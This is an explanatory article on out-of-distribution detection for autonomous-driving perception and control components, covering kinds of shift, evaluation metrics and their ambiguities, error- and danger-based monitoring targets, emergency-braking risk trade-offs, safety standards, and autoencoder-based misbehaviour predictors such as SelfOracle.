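# Out-of-distribution detection for learned components in autonomous driving

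## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a driving system

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. In an automated car, it serves as a check on the learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data. These include the object detector, which draws boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a camera image; the trajectory predictor, which estimates where those cars and pedestrians will go next; and the end-to-end driving policy, which turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. Each is dependable on inputs that resemble its training data, called in-distribution inputs. An OOD detector runs alongside a component, scores how unusual each input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit.

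Closely related tasks go by several names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, groups them under OOD detection because they all matter for the safety of autonomous systems.

The running example here is an object detector that must find cars, pedestrians, cyclists and stop signs, and whose training images all show city streets in clear daylight. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a very similar case in *RT-SDGOD*. They trained RF-DETR-L, a real-time detector, on 19,395 clear daytime driving images with seven labelled categories, then tested it in five kinds of weather and light. They used mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled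 objects with fewer false detections. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. RF-DETR-L scored 68.6 on new clear daytime images, 56.4 on clear nights, 48.2 in fog and 33.5 on rainy nights. The share of objects it missed rose from 8.6% on clear days to 28.6% in fog.

Stronger detectors raise these figures, but a gap remains. The method in *GIFT* (2026), which adapts a large pre-trained image model to the same weather benchmark, scored 76.0 on clear days and 49.9 on rainy nights.

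### Why a trained network can be confidently wrong

Training adjusts a network until its average error on the training examples is small. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out when that average is informative. Write $L(f(x_i), y_i)$ for the error of network $f$ on example $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$. Training minimises

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i),$$

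and with enough examples this comes close to the expected error on new inputs, provided that the new inputs come from the same distribution. Once the distribution changes, the guarantee lapses. A low error on daytime streets puts no bound on the error at night.

A second cause is the list of classes a detector can choose from. Supervised training normally assumes that every object belongs to one of the classes in the training set (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*). The detector therefore either gives an object from outside the list one of the listed labels or treats it as background. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) shows an example from LiDAR, the laser scanner that maps a car's surroundings as a cloud of points. The detector had no class for strollers, and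 it labelled one stroller as a bicycle and several pedestrians.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a network's confidence will fall on objects unlike those in its training data. Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the class scores typically grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax, the usual formula for confidence, depends only on those gaps. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the leading class a confidence of 73%. Ten times further out, the scores might be 20 and 10, which gives a confidence of 99.995%. *Why ReLU networks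 yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always produce high-confidence predictions far from the training data.

How much this matters on the road is less clear. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so confidence on real images cannot increase without limit. The theorem also does not cover RF-DETR-L, which is a transformer and therefore not piecewise linear. The result is best taken as showing that nothing in the design of a ReLU network lowers its confidence as inputs get farther from the training data.

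Measurements on driving data support this. Kösel and colleagues trained a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, after removing every scene that contained an object from nine rare categories such as animals, debris and strollers. They then set a minimum confidence score that 95% of known objects passed. Of the unknown objects that the detector had boxed, 63% also passed.

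Besides confidently mislabelling objects, an object detector can miss them entirely. When Zhang and colleagues made weather and lighting progressively worse, missed objects rose steadily, while wrong labels stayed rare and false detections fell slightly. They traced the misses to a reliance on small local cues, which fog can remove. Covering the few image regions that mattered most to a detection made its confidence collapse, but covering random regions of similar size barely changed it. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score for an OOD detector to check, so catching the miss requires examining the image as a whole.

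### Fog, a deer and a billboard

Three kinds of novelty can defeat the daytime detector, and they call for different evidence.

Fog causes an **appearance shift**, technically called covariate shift, in which familiar content looks different. In Tamang and colleagues' notation, the distribution of inputs changes, $P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X)$, but the correct label for a given input does not, $P^{\text{train}}(Y|X) = P^{\text{test}}(Y|X)$, so a car in fog should still be labeled a car. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including nightfall and a faulty camera that blurs images.

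An **unknown object** belongs to a class that was absent from the detector's training data. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deer on the road, which a detector trained without animals may miss or mistake for something else. Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift, but their definitions differ. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and Li and colleagues as a change in the distribution of labels, often through new categories.

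A stop sign printed on a billboard is a **contextual anomaly**. The object is familiar and may look just like the stop signs in the training images, but its setting changes its meaning, and a car that brakes for it has made a mistake. Cropping the sign out of the picture would remove all the evidence that anything is odd. (Hodge and colleagues also write of a "contextual shift", by which they mean a change in the car's surroundings, such as a detour through a tunnel because a bridge has closed.)

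Some real scenes don't fit neatly into one category. Li and colleagues mention a vehicle with a large bullbar or an unusual trailer, which belongs to a known class but has features missing from the training set. A scene can also combine an unfamiliar object with unfamiliar conditions, such as a deer in fog.

### From image to alarm in four steps

An OOD detector first **represents** the input by turning the image or LiDAR scan into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The list may come from inside the learned component, a design Hodge and colleagues call a filter, or from a separate network, which they call a wrapper. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the component it monitors.

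Next, the detector **scores** the representation, giving more unusual inputs a higher novelty score. A simple score is the distance to the nearest representation from the training set. Some published systems reverse the scale. In *ALOOD*, for example, a high score means a familiar object.

The detector then **compares** the score with a threshold $\delta$, fitted to data beforehand, and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Finally, the driving system **responds**. Hodge and colleagues mention calling on a human, switching to a safe fallback, and later using the alarm to update the data and the model. In the running example, the car might slow down in fog or treat the deer as an obstacle of unknown type.

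Kösel and colleagues' 2024 system illustrates the first three steps. For each box that the LiDAR detector proposes, the system takes 512 numbers from the detector's internal feature map at the centre of the box and combines them with an encoding of the box's dimensions and class scores. A small network converts these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is set so that about 95% of known objects score below it. The system adds around 2 milliseconds of processing time. In the scene with the stroller, it correctly marked the stroller as OOD, but it also marked a mail delivery truck, which belonged to a known class but looked unlike the other trucks.

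*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that unusual inputs get unusual representations. Many detectors use a representation from a network trained only to tell the known classes apart. The paper argues that they therefore measure whether the representation is atypical or the prediction unconfident, which is not the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. If the network gives a deer nearly the same representation as a pedestrian, no threshold applied afterwards can separate the two.

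### Encoders, cosine similarity and CLIP

The network that produces a representation is an encoder, and the representation also goes by the names embedding and latent vector. Training shapes the encoder so that inputs with similar content get similar lists of numbers. A common measure of that similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}.$$

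The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. Real representations have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If a typical daytime street has the representation (3, 4) and a new image has (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each list has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. An image at (−4, 3) gives −12 + 12 = 0, so its similarity is 0. If the novelty score is one minus the similarity, the two images score 0.04 and 1. An image at (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1 to the typical street, because the similarity depends only on direction. Ignoring length can discard useful information. In *ALOOD*, known and unknown objects separated better once Kösel and colleagues multiplied the similarity by the length of the object's representation.

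Cosine similarity also makes it possible to compare a picture with a sentence. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training data are images paired with captions. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, encodes all the images and all the captions, and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. The step then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ matching pairs become more similar and the mismatched ones less so. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to a matching pair. For image $i$, the quantity to minimise is

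$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily small differences count. A matching term does the same for each caption. Take a batch of two, with $\tau = 0.1$. If an image has similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Raising the first similarity to 0.5 brings the fraction to 0.95 and the loss down to 0.05.

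After enough of this training, a photograph of a foggy street tends to lie closer to the phrase "a street in fog" than to "a street in sunshine", even though nobody labelled it with either. Engineers can therefore describe what they expect in words and measure how far an image departs from the description. A representation built from such text, or aligned with it, is called language-informed. *ALOOD* applies this idea to LiDAR by training a small layer that places each scanned object near CLIP's encoding of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian". The method treats an object as unknown if it is far from the sentences for all the known classes.

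### Inside the design domain and still out of distribution

Engineers specify in advance the roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system should work. These conditions are its operational design domain. An OOD alarm does not necessarily mean that the car has left this domain, and Hodge and colleagues show why with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, $W$, holds everything the system could meet in the world. The design domain, $C$, is inside $W$. $C$ in turn contains $M$, the part of the design domain that the learned component has captured from its training data. $M$ itself has gaps, which they label $B$.

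Hodge and colleagues illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside $C$. A rare European sign is inside $C$ but may fall outside $M$ because it appears in only a few training images. A sign that the model failed to learn because the engineers tuned for the best overall score is a gap of type $B$. They count both the rare sign and the unlearned one as OOD for the model, even though the car is operating where its makers intended.

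If the makers of the daytime detector declare a design domain of city streets by day and night, every night image lies inside $C$ and outside $M$. The car could use a clock, a map and a weather report to confirm that it is within its permitted conditions, but the detector would still be working on unfamiliar input. If the makers restrict the design domain to daylight, the same images fall outside both regions. For a car meant to drive anywhere without human help, $C$ is as large as $W$, so any unfamiliar input is inside the design domain.

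Gaps of type $B$ are harder to catch. The unlearned sign may well resemble the training images, so a novelty score based on resemblance can be low even when the component fails. Novel inputs, inputs that cause errors and dangerous inputs overlap but are not the same, so a detector's designers have to choose which to detect.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose engineers test a detector on 100 OOD inputs and 1,000 in-distribution inputs, at two settings of the threshold. The numbers are invented.

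| Type of input | Total | Flagged at the high threshold | Flagged at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| In-distribution | 1,000 | 50 | 300 |

At the high threshold, the **false-alarm rate** is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The **miss rate** is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag, 20 out of 100, or 20%. **Recall** is the share of OOD inputs that it does flag, 80%. **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 out of 130, or 62%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.70 here and falls towards zero if either does.

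Lowering the threshold raises recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, while precision drops to 95/395, or 24%. Two summary measures cover all thresholds at once. **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so that 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. It equals the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, and straight lines through the two settings in the table give about 0.92. That sounds excellent for a detector that must flag three in ten ordinary inputs in order to catch 95% of the unusual ones. **Average precision**, also called AUPR, is precision averaged over all levels of recall. (The mAP of an object detector is built on the same calculation, applied to its boxes for each object class.)

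Precision and average precision depend on how rare the positive class, the class the evaluator is trying to find, is in the test data. If there were 10 OOD inputs instead of 100 and the error rates stayed the same, the high threshold would produce 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 14%. For the same reason, *ALOOD* reports an average precision of 99.8% when known objects are the positive class and 21.5% when unknown objects are, on the same test with the same base detector. The validation data contain 204,528 labelled known objects and 4,513 unknown ones, so random guessing would score about 98% and 2% respectively, which makes the 21.5% figure much more informative than the 99.8%.

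A detector's score also depends on whether the test counts whole images, objects or single pixels. Pixel counts give more weight to large objects. If the anomalies in a test set are an overturned trailer covering 95,000 pixels and a lost tyre covering 5,000, a detector can reach 95% recall without marking any part of the tyre. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) notes that pixel-level measures fail to evaluate small anomalies properly, and adds measures that treat each connected region as one item. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) also puts region-level measures first, for the further reason that average precision across all thresholds helps to compare methods, but a system in use has to run at one threshold.

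### The two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, and two branches of driving research have made opposite choices.

Road-anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of unusual objects, so the anomaly is the positive class. The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of anomaly pixels, then measures the share of normal pixels flagged by mistake. This share, FPR95, is a false-alarm rate here. In the table above, it is the low-threshold figure, 30%. Recent work such as *SAFe* (2026) still evaluates methods on this benchmark in the same way.

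Kösel and colleagues treat known objects as the positive class in their LiDAR work. They set the threshold so that 95% of known objects are accepted as known, and FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that are also accepted as known. FPR95 is therefore the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the table, it is the 20% figure for the high threshold.

The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 30% or 20%, depending on the definition. Because lower is better under both, a reader who confuses them won't see the mistake in a table of results. The better *ALOOD* result on this measure is 37.3%, which means that the system misses about 37% of the unknown objects it is tested on. The test includes only objects that the underlying LiDAR detector has boxed. A reader who took the figure for a false-alarm rate would wrongly conclude that the system catches 95% of unknown objects but raises many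 needless alarms.

Neither figure can be calculated from the other without the full curve of recall against false alarms. *SAFe* does report TPR5, the recall on anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Subtracting TPR5 from 100% gives the LiDAR version of FPR95, which allows a comparison in principle, although a rate over pixels still differs from a rate over objects. The ambiguity matters in practice because Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write requirements for an OOD detector as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. The detector in the table would meet a requirement of "20% at 95%" on the LiDAR definition but fail it on the road-anomaly definition.

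## Deciding which inputs the detector must catch

False-alarm and miss rates mean little until engineers decide what counts as a correct alarm. An alarm could be correct when the input is unlike the training data (novelty), when the component gets the input wrong (error), or when the vehicle would otherwise drive unsafely (danger). Often all three coincide. For example, a deer on a dark road is new to an object detector trained on clear days in the city, the detector misses it, and the car may hit it. The table shows cases for the same detector in which the three do not coincide.

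| Situation | Novel? | Error? | Danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billboard in an unfamiliar style, which the detector rightly ignores | Yes | No | No |
| A deer behind a fence, which the detector labels a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fresh snow, in which the detector finds every car but the planner assumes dry-road braking | Yes | No | Yes |
| A parked car on a distant side street, which the detector misses on a clear day | No | Yes | No |
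| A pedestrian on a crossing, whom the detector misses on a clear day | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cyclist whom the detector finds on a clear day but the planner passes too closely | No | No | Yes |

A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in the first three situations, but two of those alarms would be unnecessary. It would raise no alarm for the pedestrian on the crossing.

### Judging a monitor by the component's errors

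Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that error is the right target. They write $f$ for the network and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer to input $x$, and define the network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set depends on the network, so retraining the network changes it.

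One argument is that nobody can say exactly where novelty begins. In one experiment, images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were brightened in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any of those steps could count as the start of out-of-distribution data, and wherever the line is drawn, the network still classifies some images beyond it correctly.

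They also show that a perfect novelty detector would miss many errors. Using the known labels, they simulated a detector that flags every OOD image and nothing else, and ran it with two networks and 27 OOD datasets. When the OOD images came from new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and on adversarial images, which an attacker has changed to cause mistakes.

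Even the 93% figure is probably too optimistic, because it depends on how many of the test images are novel. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images and, necessarily, every image from a new class. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,700 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 novel ones, it makes 800 errors, and the detector catches 100, or 12.5%. If novel objects are rare on a drive, most of the component's errors may be on familiar ones.

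The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and one called Outside-the-Box caught the most errors but not the most OOD images. It rejects an input when the network's internal values fall outside the ranges they took during training. Fitting it only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77% and left precision at 68%.

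### Errors that nobody has labelled

Errors are easy to count on a labelled test set. But an input that nobody foresaw has no label, and engineers cannot know beforehand whether the component will fail on it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the definition of a model's scope "purely theoretical", since it requires the correct answer and the model's prediction for every possible input.

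One solution is to use several monitors. A novelty monitor checks only the input, an error monitor checks the network's internal values or its output, and a third checks that the system is inside its operational design domain. Researchers tested all three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The error monitor caught mistakes on 4.0% of all images and needlessly rejected another 6.6%. The novelty monitor caught about as many, 4.1%, but needlessly rejected 15.0%. Together, the three monitors caught mistakes on 9.7% of all images, just under half of the network's mistakes, and needlessly rejected another 31.1%.

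The ranking reversed on corrupted images. Under medium noise, the network failed on 60% of images. The error monitor caught failures on only 3.7% of images. The novelty monitor caught every failure, but only by rejecting every image, including the 40% that the network handled correctly. This novelty monitor was deliberately simple (it checked whether four properties, such as brightness and saturation, were within their usual ranges), so a better one might be more selective.

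Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it helps to know the threat in advance when setting a monitor's threshold. They set thresholds for 24 error monitors and tested each against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar images plus examples of the threat used in the test. When that threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone worked better than adding examples of the other eight. Results on threats that a monitor's developers had examples of are therefore likely to overstate how well it will handle new ones.

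Some detectors fail on either definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network that was trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown pictures of dogs. Every dog was novel, and the network was bound to mislabel it. The network represented dogs and cats much alike, so a common distance-based novelty score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

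Where labels exist, the component's errors are, on balance, a better standard than novelty for judging the detector. Where there are no labels, novelty is still useful as a warning that the component's measured error rate may no longer apply. Engineers can also simulate unforeseen conditions by excluding one kind of novelty, such as fog, from the detector's design and then counting the errors it catches in those conditions.

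### From the component's mistakes to the vehicle's

Errors differ greatly in their consequences. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to crash if its camera system misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than if it misses a nearby tree. They argue that a monitor should predict whether the whole decision-making system will perform poorly, and that it can use every sensor on board to do so, not only the one that feeds the learned component.

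Their view also considers how errors are spread over time. A perception model usually trains on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car may meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, so the model's errors tend to cluster. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. If they all come from one bank of fog that hides the pedestrian for seconds at a time, the chance could be close to 20%. Clustered misses are therefore much more likely to leave the car without time to brake, even though the error rate per frame is the same.

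*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) offers a way to turn this into a target for a monitor. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly plans ahead using a model of how the vehicle moves. The designers first set the largest perception error that the controller should tolerate. They then build a monitor that uses an OOD detector to predict when the error will exceed that bound. If a car's controller can tolerate an error of one metre in a pedestrian's position, the monitor should not raise an alarm for an error of 30 centimetres, even if the image is very unusual.

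Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, go further and drop the question of whether an object is known. Their detector labels every object as harmful or harmless, according to whether its base overlaps sufficiently with a danger zone ahead of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane and turns with the steering angle. Its depth in metres is

$$\text{depth} = 2 \times \text{speed} + \text{minimum safe distance},$$

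with speed in metres per second. At 5 m/s it reaches 10 metres plus the minimum. The detector receives a camera image, a LiDAR scan, the speed and the steering angle, and has to learn the rule from labelled examples because it never receives the zone's coordinates. Training used familiar objects in the CARLA driving simulator, and the test scenes added unfamiliar ones. Taha and colleagues report that the detector found those objects and labelled them by harmfulness.

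This works well for the deer, because detecting that something is in the way matters more than identifying the species. But the rule, which is presented as a proof of concept, ignores both what the object is and how it is moving. Under the rule, a plastic bag in the lane counts as harmful, and a child running towards the road counts as harmless until the child enters the zone. The zone's depth also grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s the zone covers 60 metres plus the minimum, but a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. The detector also has to find an object before it can label it.

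### What counts as an error for each component

For an image classifier, each image has one correct label and the classifier either gives it or does not.

An object detector produces many boxes, so its designers need a rule for when the whole output is wrong. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any false box. They required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least 70%, compared with 50% in Zhang and colleagues' weather tests. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) used a much looser rule. An image with obstacles was an error only if the detector found nothing, and an image without obstacles was an error if it found anything. If a pedestrian and a car are both ahead and the detector finds only the car, that is an error under a rule that penalises any missed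 object, but not under the braking rule, because the vehicle would brake anyway.

A trajectory predictor can fail on a pedestrian who looks ordinary but moves unusually, so a monitor has to examine movement as well as appearance. The vehicle can observe where the pedestrian actually went a few seconds later, which provides labels for testing without manual annotation, but too late for an alarm. The vehicle's own behaviour can also create novelty. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that collects its training data while flying slowly and cautiously. If it later flies aggressively, others will react differently and its predictions may become dangerously inaccurate. The same could happen to a car that starts to merge more assertively than the cars that gathered its data.

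An end-to-end policy outputs driving actions directly. Several actions may be safe in the same scene, so an action that differs from a human driver's is not necessarily an error. A slightly poor action can also put the car in a position that the policy's training data do not cover, where the next action is worse. Error and danger are therefore hard to separate, and a monitor has reason to judge the vehicle's action as well as the scene.

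### How many errors emergency braking can tolerate

Once the target is danger, tolerable error rates depend on what the vehicle does with an alarm. Yuhas and Easwaran worked this out for a system in which the car brakes if either an object detector finds an obstacle or an OOD detector raises an alarm. They define risk as the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, added over all such events:

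$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i P(E_i)\,S(E_i).$$

In event $E_0$, the car fails to brake for an obstacle, which could cause a head-on collision. In event $E_1$, the car brakes for no reason, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. $E_0$ has a severity rating of 3, and $E_1$ has a rating of 1. Adding an OOD detector makes $E_0$ rarer, because both detectors must now fail, and makes $E_1$ more common, because either can cause it.

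The OOD detector also takes computing time from the object detector. If either detector misses its deadline, the system discards its result, so a slow detector can cause $E_0$ just as an inaccurate one can. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore searched for the image sizes and thresholds for both detectors that gave the lowest risk without using more of the processor than the object detector did alone. They used simulated city driving from CARLA, added ten levels of rain, and treated anything above 10% rain as OOD. The hardware was a small embedded computer with 2 GB of memory.

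At four images a second, the best object detector alone had a risk of 0.634, while the best pair of object detector and OOD detector had a risk of 0.210. The processor was busy about 92% of the time in both cases. The paper reports this as a 42.3% reduction in risk, but 0.423 is the absolute difference, and the relative reduction is 67%. To make room for the OOD detector, the object detector's images had to shrink from 192 to 160 pixels on each side. At five images a second no design met the constraints, and at three the lowest risk was 0.274.

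Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. Since that event has a severity of 1, it must have occurred on more than one image in ten, or at least once every two and a half seconds on average. The test conditions were mostly rainy by design, which inflates the figure, but the result shows that a system can have a low risk score and still brake too often to be usable. The model also assumes that successive images are independent and that the test data contain the same mix of rare cases as the road. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice.

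The severities imply a minimum standard for alarms. Suppose the object detector sees no reason to brake, the OOD detector raises an alarm, and $p$ is the chance that an obstacle is there. Ignoring the alarm has an expected severity of $3p$, and braking has an expected severity of $1 - p$. Braking is better only if $3p > 1 - p$, so more than 25% of these alarms must coincide with a missed obstacle. An OOD detector that recognises rain perfectly would still increase the risk if the object detector coped well with rain.

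A gentler response is justified at a lower $p$. If slowing down prevented the collision just as well and a needless slowdown had a severity of only 0.1, the alarm would be worth acting on once $p$ passed about 3%. The tolerable false-alarm rate therefore depends as much on the kind of fallback as on the detector.

### Unknown scenarios in standards and safety cases

The main international standard on this subject is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its aim is that a vehicle should pose no unreasonable risk from gaps in its specification or from limits in the performance of its electronics. This covers a detector that works as built but performs poorly in fog. Clause 11 concerns "unknown hazardous scenarios", which an earlier ISO draft labels Area 3. The clause calls for validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk. Clause 13 extends the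 work into operation, with topics to observe and a process for resolving problems. A companion specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

In this setting, a hazard is "unknown" if engineers failed to anticipate it, whether or not it appears in the training data. Engineers know that deer cross roads, so a deer is a known hazard even if the detector's training data contains no deer. An unknown hazard may consist entirely of familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement. An OOD detector can provide some evidence about unknown scenarios, but a low rate of novelty alarms does not show that few hazards remain.

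The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The rules come in two parallel texts: UN Regulation 185, which governs the approval of vehicles from cars to buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the Global Technical Regulation requires of manufacturers: a safety management system; validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads; a safety case; and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. When the drafts came before the forum in March, the working group's co-chair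 explained that they relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers therefore carry much of the burden of deciding what an OOD detector must catch and of defending that decision.

The manufacturer does this in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as a structured chain of arguments with evidence for each step. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how each learned component could contribute to them, and derive that component's safety requirements. The evidence has to match the claim. High recall on night images supports the claim that the car recognises unfamiliar conditions, but showing that the car notices when it has missed a pedestrian requires a count of errors, and showing that it then drives safely requires tests of the vehicle.

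*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI developers, applies similar reasoning to OOD inputs. Developers should analyse whether missing such inputs would create an unacceptable safety risk or major financial damage, decide which ones the model must detect, and justify leaving out any others. For the daytime detector, leaving out fog would be hard to justify, because fog more than tripled the share of missed objects in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Developers could leave out unfamiliar billboards if tests showed that the detector ignores them, but a billboard with a stop sign printed on it would need its own analysis, because the car might brake for it.

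## Measuring novelty with an image encoder

The most important data for building a monitor for the daytime object detector are the detector's own clear daytime frames, which engineers already have. The monitor can learn what those frames have in common and score each new frame by how far it departs from them. It doesn't need examples or verbal descriptions of fog or deer.

### Reconstruction error

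An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which uses that list to produce an approximate copy $x'$. Engineers train the pair on ordinary frames until $x'$ is close to $x$. The list is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in those frames, such as a grey road below a bright sky. It should therefore rebuild a frame poorly when the frame breaks those regularities.

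In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the list, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises

$$\|x - x'\|^2 + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy. The right-hand term penalises encodings $q(z|x)$ that stray from a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from memorising a separate code for each training image. After training, the novelty score is the average squared difference between the two images. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$ with $C$ colour channels,

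$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC} \sum_{i,j,c} \left(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\right)^2.$$

A channel value of 0.8 that the decoder rebuilds as 0.5 adds 0.09 to the sum.

### SelfOracle and later tests of it

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied this score to driving in SelfOracle, a system built to predict when a simulated car was about to crash or leave the road. They modified a simulator from the online school Udacity so that night, rain, snow and fog could set in gradually during a drive. Three steering networks drove three tracks under eight conditions, at up to 30 mph. They trained the autoencoders only on sunny laps. SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. It then compares the average with a threshold from a Gamma curve fitted to scores from normal driving.

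With the threshold set for an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, the VAE version warned of 405 out of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of normal driving, or roughly one a minute, and in 11.9% of the safe windows in changed weather or light. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not match its results.) A stricter threshold cut false alarms in normal driving to 0.2%, but detection fell to 56%.

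For the 11.9% figure, Stocco and Calzana counted an alarm as false if no failure followed. Many of those alarms probably detected conditions that were new but that the car could handle. Detection also worked well as early as six seconds before a failure. Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be because bad weather built up gradually on the tracks and signs of trouble were present long before the car left the road.

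*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later tested the VAE version on 265 failures in the same simulator. The monitor detected 95% of the failures in extreme weather and 84% of those in milder weather, but only 57% of those caused by a badly trained steering network on a sunny day. The lower rate is to be expected, because the monitor examines only the image, and a sunny image doesn't reveal a defect in the steering network.

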